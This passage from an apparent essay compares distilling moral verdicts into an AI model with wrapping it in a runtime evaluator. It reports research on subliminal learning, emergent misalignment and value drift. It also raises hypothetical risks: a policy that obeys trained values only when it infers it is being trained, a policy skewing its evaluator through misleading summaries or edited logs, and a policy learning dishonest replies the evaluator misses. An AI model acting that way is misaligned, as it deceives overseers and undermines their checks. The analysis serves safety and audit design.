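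Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stated reasons, because Claude's rewriting could also have improved the replies in other ways. It is also a company's test of its own models on a small set of scenarios. The first result is still a warning for anyone distilling moral verdicts, because thousands of correct decisions in nearly identical cases taught the model surprisingly little. Training on the imitation scenarios also didn't reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. A developer who tested a distilled policy only on dilemmas like those in its training data could therefore miss misbehaviour in other situations.

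To apply the lesson, a developer could have each training reply explain its verdict. The reply to the carer might say that a lie would spare the parent today but would deceive someone who trusts her, and that gentle honesty does reasonably well on both counts. The developer can draw this explanation from the theories' scores, which are lost if it stores only the winning option. Anthropic has also proposed "model spec midtraining", on the hypothesis that demonstrations alone don't fully specify what the model should learn. Before fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the principles behind them. For the carer's assistant, the documents could describe the three theories and explain why the developer gives deontology a credence of 0.35.

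A policy could also respond to how people tell a story instead of what happened in it. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. One language model rewrote the posts while keeping the conflict the same, and four others judged the results. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is roughly what chance would produce, since the same model gave a different verdict on an identical post 4 to 13 per cent of the time. Retelling the story in a neutral first-person or third-person voice changed 24.3 per cent of the verdicts.

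Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers varied only the order of verdict and explanation, or the position of the instructions in the prompt, the verdicts agreed 67.6 per cent of the time. Part of the 24.3 per cent may have the same cause, because the retold stories came with differently worded questions. The changes were most common in ambiguous cases, where a developer's credences are also most likely to decide the outcome.

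Newer models have since replaced the four models. A wrapper would not necessarily do better, because its evaluator, if it is a language model, might score the carer's three replies differently when a neighbour tells the story. But that instability would affect only the scores, and the credences would stay at their intended values.

### Traits inherited from the evaluator

Suppose the developer uses one language model to score the replies and to write the winning ones, and this model tends to flatter people. None of the three theories has a rule about flattery, so the verdicts neither reward nor penalise it. The distilled policy may still acquire the habit, possibly from data in which no reader would notice flattery.

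Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a student model on the sequences, then ask it about animals. The student tends to favour cats, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

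Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to a shared starting point. If two networks begin with the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's outputs can make it more like the other network, even in ways unrelated to those outputs. They found no transfer between models with independent starting points. This suggests using an evaluator from a different model family than the policy as a precaution.

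Newer work makes that precaution look weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teacher models a preference for a particular animal and trained student models on number sequences the teachers generated. They repeated this under many settings and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

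| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The preference can therefore pass between unrelated models, though usually in a much weaker form. Using a different model family seems worthwhile if the policy learns from the evaluator's text. It may help less if the policy learns from the evaluator's probabilities for each possible next token, a richer signal that developers often use to train small models. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teachers and students from the same model. In tests with larger models and other families, the preference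 passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Avoiding low-rank training, which adjusts a model through a small set of added parameters, doesn't clearly help either. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains subliminal learning as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activations that pushes its answers towards the trait. In its experiments, the effect occurred only with low-rank training. However, Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer when they trained all of a model's parameters.

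Such a signal is hard to filter out. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. A search of the data for mentions of animals would have found nothing. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports a related problem in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example replies. Removing examples with an unwanted property often worked surprisingly poorly. The paper examines three traits in Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations it considers for the filters' failure, and may not be the right one.

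Favourite animals are very different from moral leanings, and most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used models with only 160 million parameters. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* notes that transfer between different models is possible when the training questions cover a broad range of meanings, as moral dilemmas would. An evaluator inside a wrapper can also be biased, and a bias towards flattery could affect which candidate it chooses. But the policy would still write the candidates, and the evaluator's biases would not change the policy's parameters.

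### Changes made by later training

A developer will probably keep training the carer's assistant after it has learned the verdicts, perhaps to fill in insurance forms or write software for a care agency. Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) quotes one answer, in which the model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, conclude that researchers don't understand language models well enough to know what fine-tuning will do.

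Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage is broad but uneven, so checking a few moral questions after an update could miss it. They also found that a model's internal activations before the narrow training could help predict which of its answers would become misaligned. A developer might use this to decide which dilemmas to test first.

Training on insecure code is an extreme case because it teaches the model to do something harmful. Training on insurance forms would presumably do less damage, but it may not be entirely safe. Bombaerts (2026), in *From Morality Installation in LLMs to LLMs in Morality-as-a-System*, cites earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety behaviour and that someone can weaken it deliberately with as few as ten well-chosen examples. He argues that developers should monitor a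 model's moral behaviour throughout its use instead of treating it as settled at training. The paper reports no new experiments, but its argument fits the evidence on how easily training changes a model's values.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of when those changes occur. They saved copies of Llama and Qwen models throughout training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral on the issue. A stance's drift magnitude is the change in its average probability between two points in training. Its drift time is the fraction of training that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

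Supervised fine-tuning had large, early effects. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first 9 per cent of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral reply barely changed, while that of a supportive reply rose by 0.15. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these shifts in opinion were a side effect.

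With two popular datasets, preference training usually changed the models' stances much less, though one algorithm increased support for action on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally weak effect to the data, in which the two replies in each pair differed mostly in style and length. They therefore built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one reply in favour of a position and one against it. With this dataset, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on such pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 0.53. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty left that support unchanged, although weakening the penalty allowed more change.

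A lie and a gentle truth differ in more than style, so preference training should be able to teach the carer's verdicts. For the same reason, later preference data with a different moral slant could undo them. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on everyday conversations might undo them even faster. This is plausible but untested, because Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models that had not yet been trained on values. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* also finds that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, although the researchers don't extend this to other models.

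In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the improvements from training on constitutional documents and good example replies persisted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the earlier training. If the care agency trained the assistant to sell extra services, the reward would encourage it to be less candid, and the earlier improvements might not last.

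A policy that had preferences before its moral training might also follow the new verdicts only when it infers that it is being trained, and return to its old preferences once deployed.

### Measuring drift with implied credences

The simplest test for drift is to give the aggregation rule and the policy the same new dilemmas and count how often they disagree. If they disagree often, the developer can look for the policy's implied credences, which are the ones that would best explain its choices. The developer can estimate these without assuming that the policy contains anything like a list of theories and weights, just as an economist can estimate what a commuter would pay to save ten minutes without assuming that the commuter has ever worked it out.

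A single choice reveals little. Suppose the policy has to choose between the lie and the blunt truth. Utilitarianism and care ethics both score the lie five points higher, and deontology scores the truth ten points higher. If d is the credence in deontology, MEC recommends the truth when

10d > 5(1 − d), so d > 1/3

If care ethics is fixed at 0.20, this means the utilitarian credence is below about 0.47. That range includes the intended value of 0.45, but also 0.10. If care ethics isn't fixed, a developer can't use the choice to distinguish credence in care ethics from credence in utilitarianism, because both theories favour the lie by the same amount. When the gentle deferral is also available, it wins for eight-ninths of all possible combinations of credences, so a developer learns almost nothing about the credences when the model chooses it.

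A developer therefore needs many dilemmas that divide the theories in different ways, including some in which the intended credences only narrowly favour one option. *Right vs. Right* (2024) contains 1,730 dilemmas, written by language models, in which both options have real value, but someone would still have to score the options under each theory. The dilemmas must also differ from the training cases to reveal habits such as postponing bad news. Fitting the credences to the policy's choices is better than fitting them to its stated reasons, because those reasons can support different theories. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* that models' reasoning tended towards deontology and their later explanations towards consequentialism.

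The fit can use the formula for the ideal trained policy. The probability of reply a is proportional to

p₀(a) · exp(Σᵢ cᵢ · CWᵢ(a) / β)

where p₀ is the starting policy and β the strength of the KL penalty. The developer looks for the values of cᵢ and β that make the observed choices most probable. Leaving out p₀ would be a mistake. At β = 1, the ideal policy in the carer example still lies more often than it tells the blunt truth, because the starting policy was so inclined to lie. Someone who ignored this would infer a deontological credence below one-third and report drift, although the training had worked perfectly.

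Even unlimited data can't separate a theory's credence from the scale of its scores. If the person measuring drift scored deontology from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 10, the same choices would imply credences of about 0.63 in utilitarianism, 0.10 in deontology and 0.28 in care ethics. The implied credences also depend on the assumed aggregation rule. Choosing the blunt truth over the lie implies a deontological credence above 0.33 under MEC, but above 0.50 under weighted Borda. Implied credences are therefore meaningful only together with the scores and rule used to infer them, so a developer should keep both fixed when comparing versions of a policy.

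There may also be no credences that fit the policy's verdicts. Suppose the policy favours telling the parent the blunt truth but lying to a colleague about a dull presentation. In the colleague's case, utilitarianism and care ethics both score the lie 6 and the truth 5, while deontology scores them 0 and 10. Telling the parent the truth requires a deontological credence above 1/3, but lying to the colleague requires one below 1/11. Likewise, if the policy gives one verdict when the carer tells the story and another when a neighbour tells it, though the facts and theory scores are the same, no fixed credences can explain both verdicts except as noise.

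Comparing how well different credences predict the policy's choices can help a developer find the cause of a departure. Suppose the intended credences correctly predict 80 per cent of the choices. If other credences predict 95 per cent, the policy behaves much as if it used those credences instead. If the best-fitting credences predict only 82 per cent, a change in credences is probably not the main problem. The policy may have learned a different pattern, or the theory scores used in the test may be wrong.

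### When training is more stable than instructions

Trained behaviour can also be quite stable, and Maiya and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They trained three language models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters, to adopt 11 personas, including one that is sarcastic, one that is loving, one devoted to human flourishing and one that hides malice in helpful advice. A larger model first wrote replies in character, and each smaller model learned to prefer these to its own ordinary replies. They then trained each smaller model on reflections it wrote about its character and conversations it held with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues cite subliminal learning as one reason to expect a model's own output to reinforce a persona, so the effect that might corrupt a distilled policy can also be useful.

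To test how deeply the models had learned their personas, the researchers told them, for example, to stop role-playing or to answer in a neutral style. They then checked whether a separate classifier could still identify the persona from the reply. When the persona came only from a system prompt (instructions given at run time), the models often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs, preserved the persona well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average across the three models.

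In a second test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then had to continue the conversation. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the fully trained models and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained without the self-generated data. This comparison does not cover prompting. A language model acting as judge found the trained replies more coherent than the prompted ones in 89 per cent of comparisons for Llama and 93 per cent for Qwen, but in only 57 per cent for Gemma.

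Training also made different models more alike. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly let each model choose between two traits from a list of about 150, and a judge inferred the choice from the model's reply. This revealed-preference test is much like fitting credences to choices. The correlation between the models' rankings of the traits averaged 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried that the starting policy will distort the carer's verdicts.

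These results favour distillation over putting the credences in a system prompt, where a user's instructions can compete with them. They don't show that distillation is more stable than a wrapper, because a carer who tells the assistant to stop role-playing doesn't change credences stored in a separate module. Resisting such instructions also isn't always desirable, since a person who asks a sarcastic assistant for a neutral answer should usually get one.

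A persona is also much easier to recognise than a set of credences. If the deontological credence implied by the policy's choices fell from 0.35 to 0.33 and the utilitarian credence rose by the same amount, the assistant could remain recognisably kind and thoughtful. But under MEC, the lie would now score slightly higher than the blunt truth.

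## Can the policy undermine a runtime wrapper?

A wrapper's credences stay fixed, but they only determine how the module combines the scores it receives. The policy still determines which replies the evaluator scores, and often what information the evaluator has about the case. An assistant can therefore act against its developer's intentions while the aggregation rule works as designed. Ordinary habits from training can cause this, even if the policy isn't trying to get round the wrapper.

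### What the policy supplies

The wrapper can send the gentle deferral only if the policy generates it, which happens in about 15 per cent of batches of eight replies. If later training made the assistant blunter and cut the chance that any one reply is the deferral from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the deferral would appear in only 4 per cent of batches. The carer would then get worse answers even though the wrapper had not changed.

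The policy may also write the description of the case. Suppose the evaluator reads the policy's summary instead of the carer's own words, and the summary exaggerates by saying that any hint of bad news leaves the parent distressed for days. The evaluator lowers the deferral's score from 7 to 2 under utilitarianism and from 9 to 3 under care ethics, and gives the blunt truth 1 under both. The totals are now 5.00 for the lie, 4.30 for the deferral and 4.15 for the blunt truth, so the wrapper sends the lie.

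A chatbot's developer can avoid this by showing the evaluator the original message. This is harder for an agent that has spent an hour reading emails and ringing care agencies, because the full record may be too long to score without being summarized. Even an accurate summary may change the evaluator's verdict, given how many verdicts changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the same conflicts retold in a neutral voice.

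Under some rules, including Borda, a candidate can change the result without being chosen, as the doomsday option did under variance voting. Suppose the policy adds a second, clumsier lie to the three replies in the carer example, and it scores 7.5 under utilitarianism, 0 under deontology and 6 under care ethics. No theory ranks it above the first lie, but utilitarianism ranks it above the deferral. On the weighted Borda scores used earlier, the first lie rises from 0.20 to 0.85 and the deferral only from 0.40 to 0.50, so the wrapper now sends the first lie. A policy that tends to produce several versions of the same lie could cause this by accident. MEC would still choose the deferral.

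### Steps that pass one at a time

An agent's conduct can also be worse than any of its separate actions. Suppose the agent managing the parent's home care considers three steps, which the theories score relative to leaving things as they are:

| Step | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Care ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the parent a small untruth about a bill | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Keep a costly promise to the old agency | −3 | +1 | +1 |
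| Replace a familiar carer, as the contract allows | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| All three steps | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When only two options are compared at a time, Borda and variance voting choose the one that any two of the carer's three theories prefer. The wrapper therefore approves every step, although every theory ranks taking all three below doing nothing. MEC would allow only the third step. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* that My Favourite Theory can likewise prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse according to every theory the person has any credence in, and that the problem extends to other methods that avoid comparing value between theories, including Borda and variance normalisation.

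This is a fault in the rule, but the policy influences how often it matters. If the agent had proposed the three steps as one plan, the wrapper would have rejected it. MEC has a related weakness when harm comes from repetition. One reminder to a relative about money may score well, and so may the thirtieth if the evaluator scores it without considering the earlier ones. Actions that never go through the wrapper, such as notes the agent saves for later, get no score.

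Looking further ahead helps, but it takes a lot of computation. Run-time protection for robots and game-playing agents is called a shield or safety filter. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that prevents collisions in a two-player version of the game Snake. Calculating the risks up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps, so the shield's guarantees cover only the next several steps. Snake also has exact rules, which the care of an elderly parent lacks.

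### Training with the wrapper in place

If a shield blocks every bad action during training, the policy may never learn to avoid those actions itself. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show why, using a mask that stops a game-playing agent from choosing invalid moves. Suppose four moves are equally likely and the agent gets a reward for choosing the first. Without a mask, training raises the first move's score by 0.75 and lowers each of the others by 0.25, before scaling by the learning rate. If the mask blocks one of the other moves, the first move's score rises by 0.67, the scores of the two remaining valid moves fall by 0.33 each, and the blocked move's score doesn't change, so the policy isn't trained to avoid it.

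Some designs deliberately leave safety to a filter. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a robot's policy on its task reward alone while a learned filter corrects unsafe actions. They prove that a perfect filter and a fully optimised policy would together achieve the best safe performance wherever safety is possible, but they offer no guarantee for the imperfect filter they use. In a simulated walking task, their humanoid robot relied on the filter to reach a safety rate of 99.95 per cent, and it kept 97 per cent of the return it earned without a filter.

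Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured what happens when it doesn't. They trained simulated drones to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Some trained without a filter, while others trained with one and received a penalty for each correction it made. The table gives their tracking scores out of 250:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
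|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a light penalty, the drone relied so heavily on the filter that it could barely follow the course without it. Heavier penalties restored the tracking score, but every type of drone still broke the safety limits when the researchers removed the filter.

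The Snake agents were less dependent on the shield. Without it, an agent that had trained unshielded won 870 of 1,000 games, and one that had trained with the shield won 698. Penalising the agent for every blocked move raised the latter figure to 741 or 776, depending on how strict the shield was. With the shield on, all of these agents won between 906 and 925 games. The paper suggests that agents learned less from the penalties than from real collisions because the penalties applied to moves that might lead to a crash later, not to the moves that caused one.

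Huang and Ontañón's agents, which gathered resources in a strategy game, scored 40 on every map with the mask. When it was removed, they scored 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest, so they had come to depend on it. They still did better than agents trained with penalties for invalid moves instead of a mask, which scored 1 or less on all but the smallest map.

Training with a filter can also make a policy rely on it less. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made fewer corrections to a drifting car as training progressed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that agents continued to perform well when the researchers gradually withdrew the shield. These agents still committed some violations, but considerably fewer than agents trained without a shield. *Safe Reinforcement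 Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) claims strong safety guarantees in deployment for agents penalized for actions the shield interrupts.

Such penalties can be hard to set. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often an agent triggered its shield, while a penalty of 0.1 made it avoid triggering the shield however much its task performance suffered. A carer's assistant whose penalty is too large might avoid every difficult subject.

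A developer can avoid the problem of removal by keeping the filter on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a filter does not reduce long-run performance if the same filter runs in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that a shield added only after training can interfere more harmfully, because the policy may have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield keeps interrupting.

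These shields enforce physical limits and game rules, which are much easier to check than whether a reply is honest. A moral evaluator will miss some bad replies, and a policy rewarded for whatever passes will tend to produce more of the kind it misses. Suppose an evaluator catches 99 per cent of one kind of dishonest reply and 50 per cent of another. If the first kind makes up nine-tenths of an assistant's dishonest replies, the evaluator catches 94 per cent overall. If training reverses the proportions, it catches only 55 per cent. A developer who measured the catch rate only before training would badly overestimate how well the wrapper worked afterwards.

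### Biases in the evaluator

The evaluator can be wrong even if the policy never adapts to it. A language model asked to score replies by deontological standards may let other moral views influence its scores. If 5 per cent of the deontological score for the carer's replies came from utilitarian reasoning, MEC would prefer the lie to the blunt truth. At 50 per cent, the wrapper would behave as if the developer had given deontology a credence of 0.175 instead of the 0.35 set in the configuration file.

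*MoReBench* (2025) found some evidence of such leanings. It tested models on 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 expert criteria, plus 150 examples that called for reasoning within five ethical frameworks. The models favored some frameworks, such as Bentham's act utilitarianism and Kant's deontology, possibly as a side effect of how developers train them. Their scores in mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning didn't predict how well they reasoned about morality, so a developer can't assume that the evaluator best at mathematics will represent care ethics fairly.

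A specialised classifier may not be reliable either. The fairness classifier that Mujtaba and colleagues used on the MACHIAVELLI games missed a third of the unfair actions, and its reported scores imply that only about one in 75 of its warnings was correct. They attribute these poor results partly to a shortage of examples. In a moral wrapper, errors like these would distort the scores before the credences had any effect.

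Developers may also want an evaluator that is smaller than the policy, because it has to score every candidate under every theory. If the policy predicts the consequences of a reply better than the evaluator does, the evaluator may give an inaccurate utilitarian score or rely on the policy's own account of what will happen. Using a copy of the policy as the evaluator would remove the gap in ability, but the copy would probably share the policy's blind spots. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering a language model's inputs or outputs to prevent harmful content can be computationally intractable.

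### When somebody changes the module

A wrapper keeps its moral settings in one place, which makes them easy to change for better or worse. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots and two floor buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a human who didn't know which button was right. The other had this information and an "ethical layer" that, about once a second, predicted the outcomes of five actions and chose the best one for the "human". When the "human" headed for the wrong button, the helper waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

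The researchers then changed the single line of code that set the value of an outcome. When the robot valued only its own result, it ignored the "human" and went to the correct button itself. When it valued the opposite of the human's result, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the "human" was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing. The robot could use the same predictions to cause harm as effectively as it had used them to help. The "human" was programmed to follow any suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the trick would work on people.

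Run-time shaping can also work against moral training. Mujtaba and colleagues used their harm classifiers to steer the agent trained with an artificial conscience towards violations. The table shows its results with the classifiers given 80 per cent of the weight:

| Measure (violations: random = 100) | Conscience agent | After steering towards violations | Reward-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 102 | 163 | 162 |
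| Deception | 98 | 162 | 142 |
| Unfairness | 121 | 108 | 172 |
| All violations | 106 | 111 | 162 |
| Game points (% of maximum) | 27.7 | 14.6 | 29.7 |

The agent steered towards killing did so as often as it would have without moral training, and the one steered towards deception deceived more often than the reward-only agent. Mujtaba and colleagues present this control as useful when the original moral training was mistaken, but it also means moral training offers limited protection against a misused wrapper.

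The experiment doesn't show that steering erased the conscience, though. Total violations hardly rose on average across agents that were each steered towards one kind of harm, and unfairness fell. Heavy steering in any direction also makes an agent's choices depend less on its own training. When the researchers steered the reward-only agent towards killing at the same strength, its killings fell from 162 to 144. They suggest that its violations were already high and that classifier errors may have skewed the results.

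### How a developer can respond

Access control guards against unauthorised changes to the module. The policy doesn't need write access to the credences, the rule or the evaluator, and a developer can require a second person to approve any change. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a robot that has to verify its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if the check fails. They think this is feasible but doubt that it would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse requires regulation and law. Access control also doesn't stop the policy from influencing the verdict through the candidates and descriptions it is supposed to provide.

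Independent evaluators can help catch dishonest replies. If two evaluators each miss 10 per cent of dishonest replies and their errors are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. If they make the same errors, the second adds nothing, which is a reason to use models from different families and give each the original record. More evaluators also mean more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good replies, a wrapper that blocks a reply whenever either objects could block nearly 10 per cent of good replies.

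A developer can also make refusal the default, so the wrapper blocks an action unless the evaluators clearly approve it. This works for a chatbot, because a carer who is refused can ask again or ring a relative. It works less well for an agent when doing nothing also causes harm. In some scenes of the MACHIAVELLI games, every available action involves a violation. The home-care agent left the parent without help when it cancelled one agency and then refused to make a false declaration to the next.

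Robot engineers have had to plan for cases where no action is safe enough. The Snake shield then allows the safest one available. Zhang and colleagues' filter instead moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm, so a humanoid that can't recover from a hard push gives up its balance and falls away from the person beside it. A moral wrapper could do something similar by including refusal among the candidates and scoring it under every theory. Leaving the parent without care would then score low, and the agent might refer the decision to the family before cancelling the first agency.

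## Which design can be audited, and what would an auditor see?

Suppose the carer's brother complains about what the assistant told their parent, and the developer brings in an auditor. The auditor may want to know which credences and rule the developer intended, how the system reached its verdict in this case, whether the verdict determined what the assistant did, and whether the inputs were sound. These questions need separate answers because a wrapper can correctly apply the intended credences to scores that make no sense.

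| Question | Runtime wrapper | Distilled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which credences and rule did the developer intend? | The settings in force at the time | Records of how the developer made the training data |
| How did the system reach this verdict? | Logged scores and arithmetic | Stored scores for training cases, nothing for new ones |
| Did the verdict determine the action? | Compare the winning candidate with what the system sent or did | Only indirect evidence, from tests |
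| Were the inputs sound? | Check the evaluator's scores and the description of the case | Check the scores behind the training data and how well the cases match real use |

### What a wrapper's log proves

A wrapper can record each step as it happens. If the policy wrote eight drafts in reply to the carer, the log might contain:

| Candidate | Drafts | Utilitarianism (0.45) | Deontology (0.35) | Care ethics (0.20) | Total | Action |
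|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lie | 5 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 5.00 | Not sent |
| B: blunt truth | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 5.25 | Not sent |
| C: truthful, gentle deferral | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.75 | Sent |

The log would also include the time, the rule (MEC), the threshold for referring close cases to a person, the versions of the settings and the evaluator, and the exact text of every draft and the sent message.

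The auditor can redo the sum for C: 0.45 × 7 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.20 × 9 = 7.75. C leads B by 2.50, which is above the referral threshold of 1, so the wrapper followed its instructions in not referring the case. Utilitarianism contributes 0.45 × (7 − 3) = 1.80 to that lead, care ethics 1.40 and deontology −0.70. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using Shapley values, which measure each contributor's average marginal effect, to share a system's proceeds among the people who supply its component models. For a weighted sum such as MEC, the theories' Shapley values are the three contributions above.

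The log also shows which scores deserve a closer look. Even if care ethics had given C a score of 0, C would still have won with 5.95. C's utilitarian score would have had to fall from 7 to about 1.4 for B to tie. But if the policy hadn't proposed C, an error of 0.6 in the lie's utilitarian score would have been enough to put the lie ahead of the blunt truth. The chatbots that Ouwerx and colleagues tested typically erred by more than two points on a scale of this length.

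To check that the verdict determined the action, the auditor compares C's text with the message the carer received. A later step might have shortened the message, and an agent might have taken other actions that never went through the wrapper. The auditor can also use the drafts to judge whether the wrapper affected the message. Seven of the eight were lies or blunt truths, so the wrapper probably changed what the carer read. If all eight had been gentle deferrals, it would have changed nothing. Over thousands of cases, the auditor could work out how often the wrapper changes the message and notice if the policy was proposing gentle deferrals less often.

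All this assumes that only the module can write to the log. If the policy can write or edit it, the log is not independent evidence of what happened.

Such logs would contain the carer's messages and details of her parent's health, so a developer has to limit who can read them and how long they are kept. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, those systems will have to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. They will also have to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. These duties apply whether a system uses a wrapper or a distilled policy, but they cover only particular uses, such as some systems for hiring or for deciding who gets public benefits. An assistant that advises a carer may not be covered.

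### Why did the lie score 8?

The log records that the lie scored 8 under utilitarianism, but not why. Suppose the evaluator would give an undiscovered lie 9 points and a discovered one 1 point. A score of 8 then implies a 12.5 per cent chance that the parent finds out. If a neighbour who knew the pet visits every day, the chance might be nearer 50 per cent, in which case the score should be about 5. The log would look the same whether the evaluator left out the neighbour or factored in that she could keep a secret.

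A developer could make the evaluator record its factual estimates separately from its moral scores. The auditor could then compare the estimates with what happened, but only for the options that the assistant chose. If the assistant never lies, for example, the auditor can't check the evaluator's estimates of how often lies would be discovered. No later event can confirm a deontological score, so the auditor could instead ask specialists to score a sample of cases without seeing the evaluator's answers, or could reword a case and see whether the scores change.

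*Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) ranks systems by how well people can understand them. Black boxes are at the bottom, followed by black boxes with explanations added afterwards, then systems whose learning process people understand formally. "Decomposable" systems, which give an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision, are at the top. A wrapper that uses a language model as its evaluator belongs at both ends of the ranking, because anyone can follow the weighted sum but nobody can fully follow how the model arrived at the nine scores.

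Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose a log for systems that resolve conflicts between values. The system would choose its rule and its reply before writing the final text, then record the decision in fixed fields, such as the type of conflict, its severity and what the system sacrificed. This gives the system less room to invent a plausible explanation afterwards. They apply MEC only to options that break no hard constraint, and suggest rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 over those options.

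An auditor would need a record of that rescaling. In the carer's case, the lie scores 0.59 after rescaling, the blunt truth 0.35 and the deferral 0.84. An auditor with only the raw scores and credences would mistakenly conclude that the module had ranked the lie and the blunt truth in the wrong order.

Hughes and Nguyen also ask whether better measurement would make a conflict disappear. Once the evaluator accounts for the talkative neighbour, the lie's utilitarian score falls to 5 and all three theories rank the deferral above the lie. That part of the conflict came from a factual mistake, which an engineer can fix without changing the credences. The theories still rank the deferral and the blunt truth differently. Separating factual mistakes from moral disagreements is useful, but the proposal is untested, and its small benchmark checks only whether a system follows the framework, not whether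 its decisions are morally right.

### A system whose voters people could inspect

People without technical training can inspect an aggregation system if its parts are simple enough. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food with recipient organisations. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations each built a model of how the charity should allocate donations, using eight factors such as travel time, poverty rate and the time since an organisation last received food.

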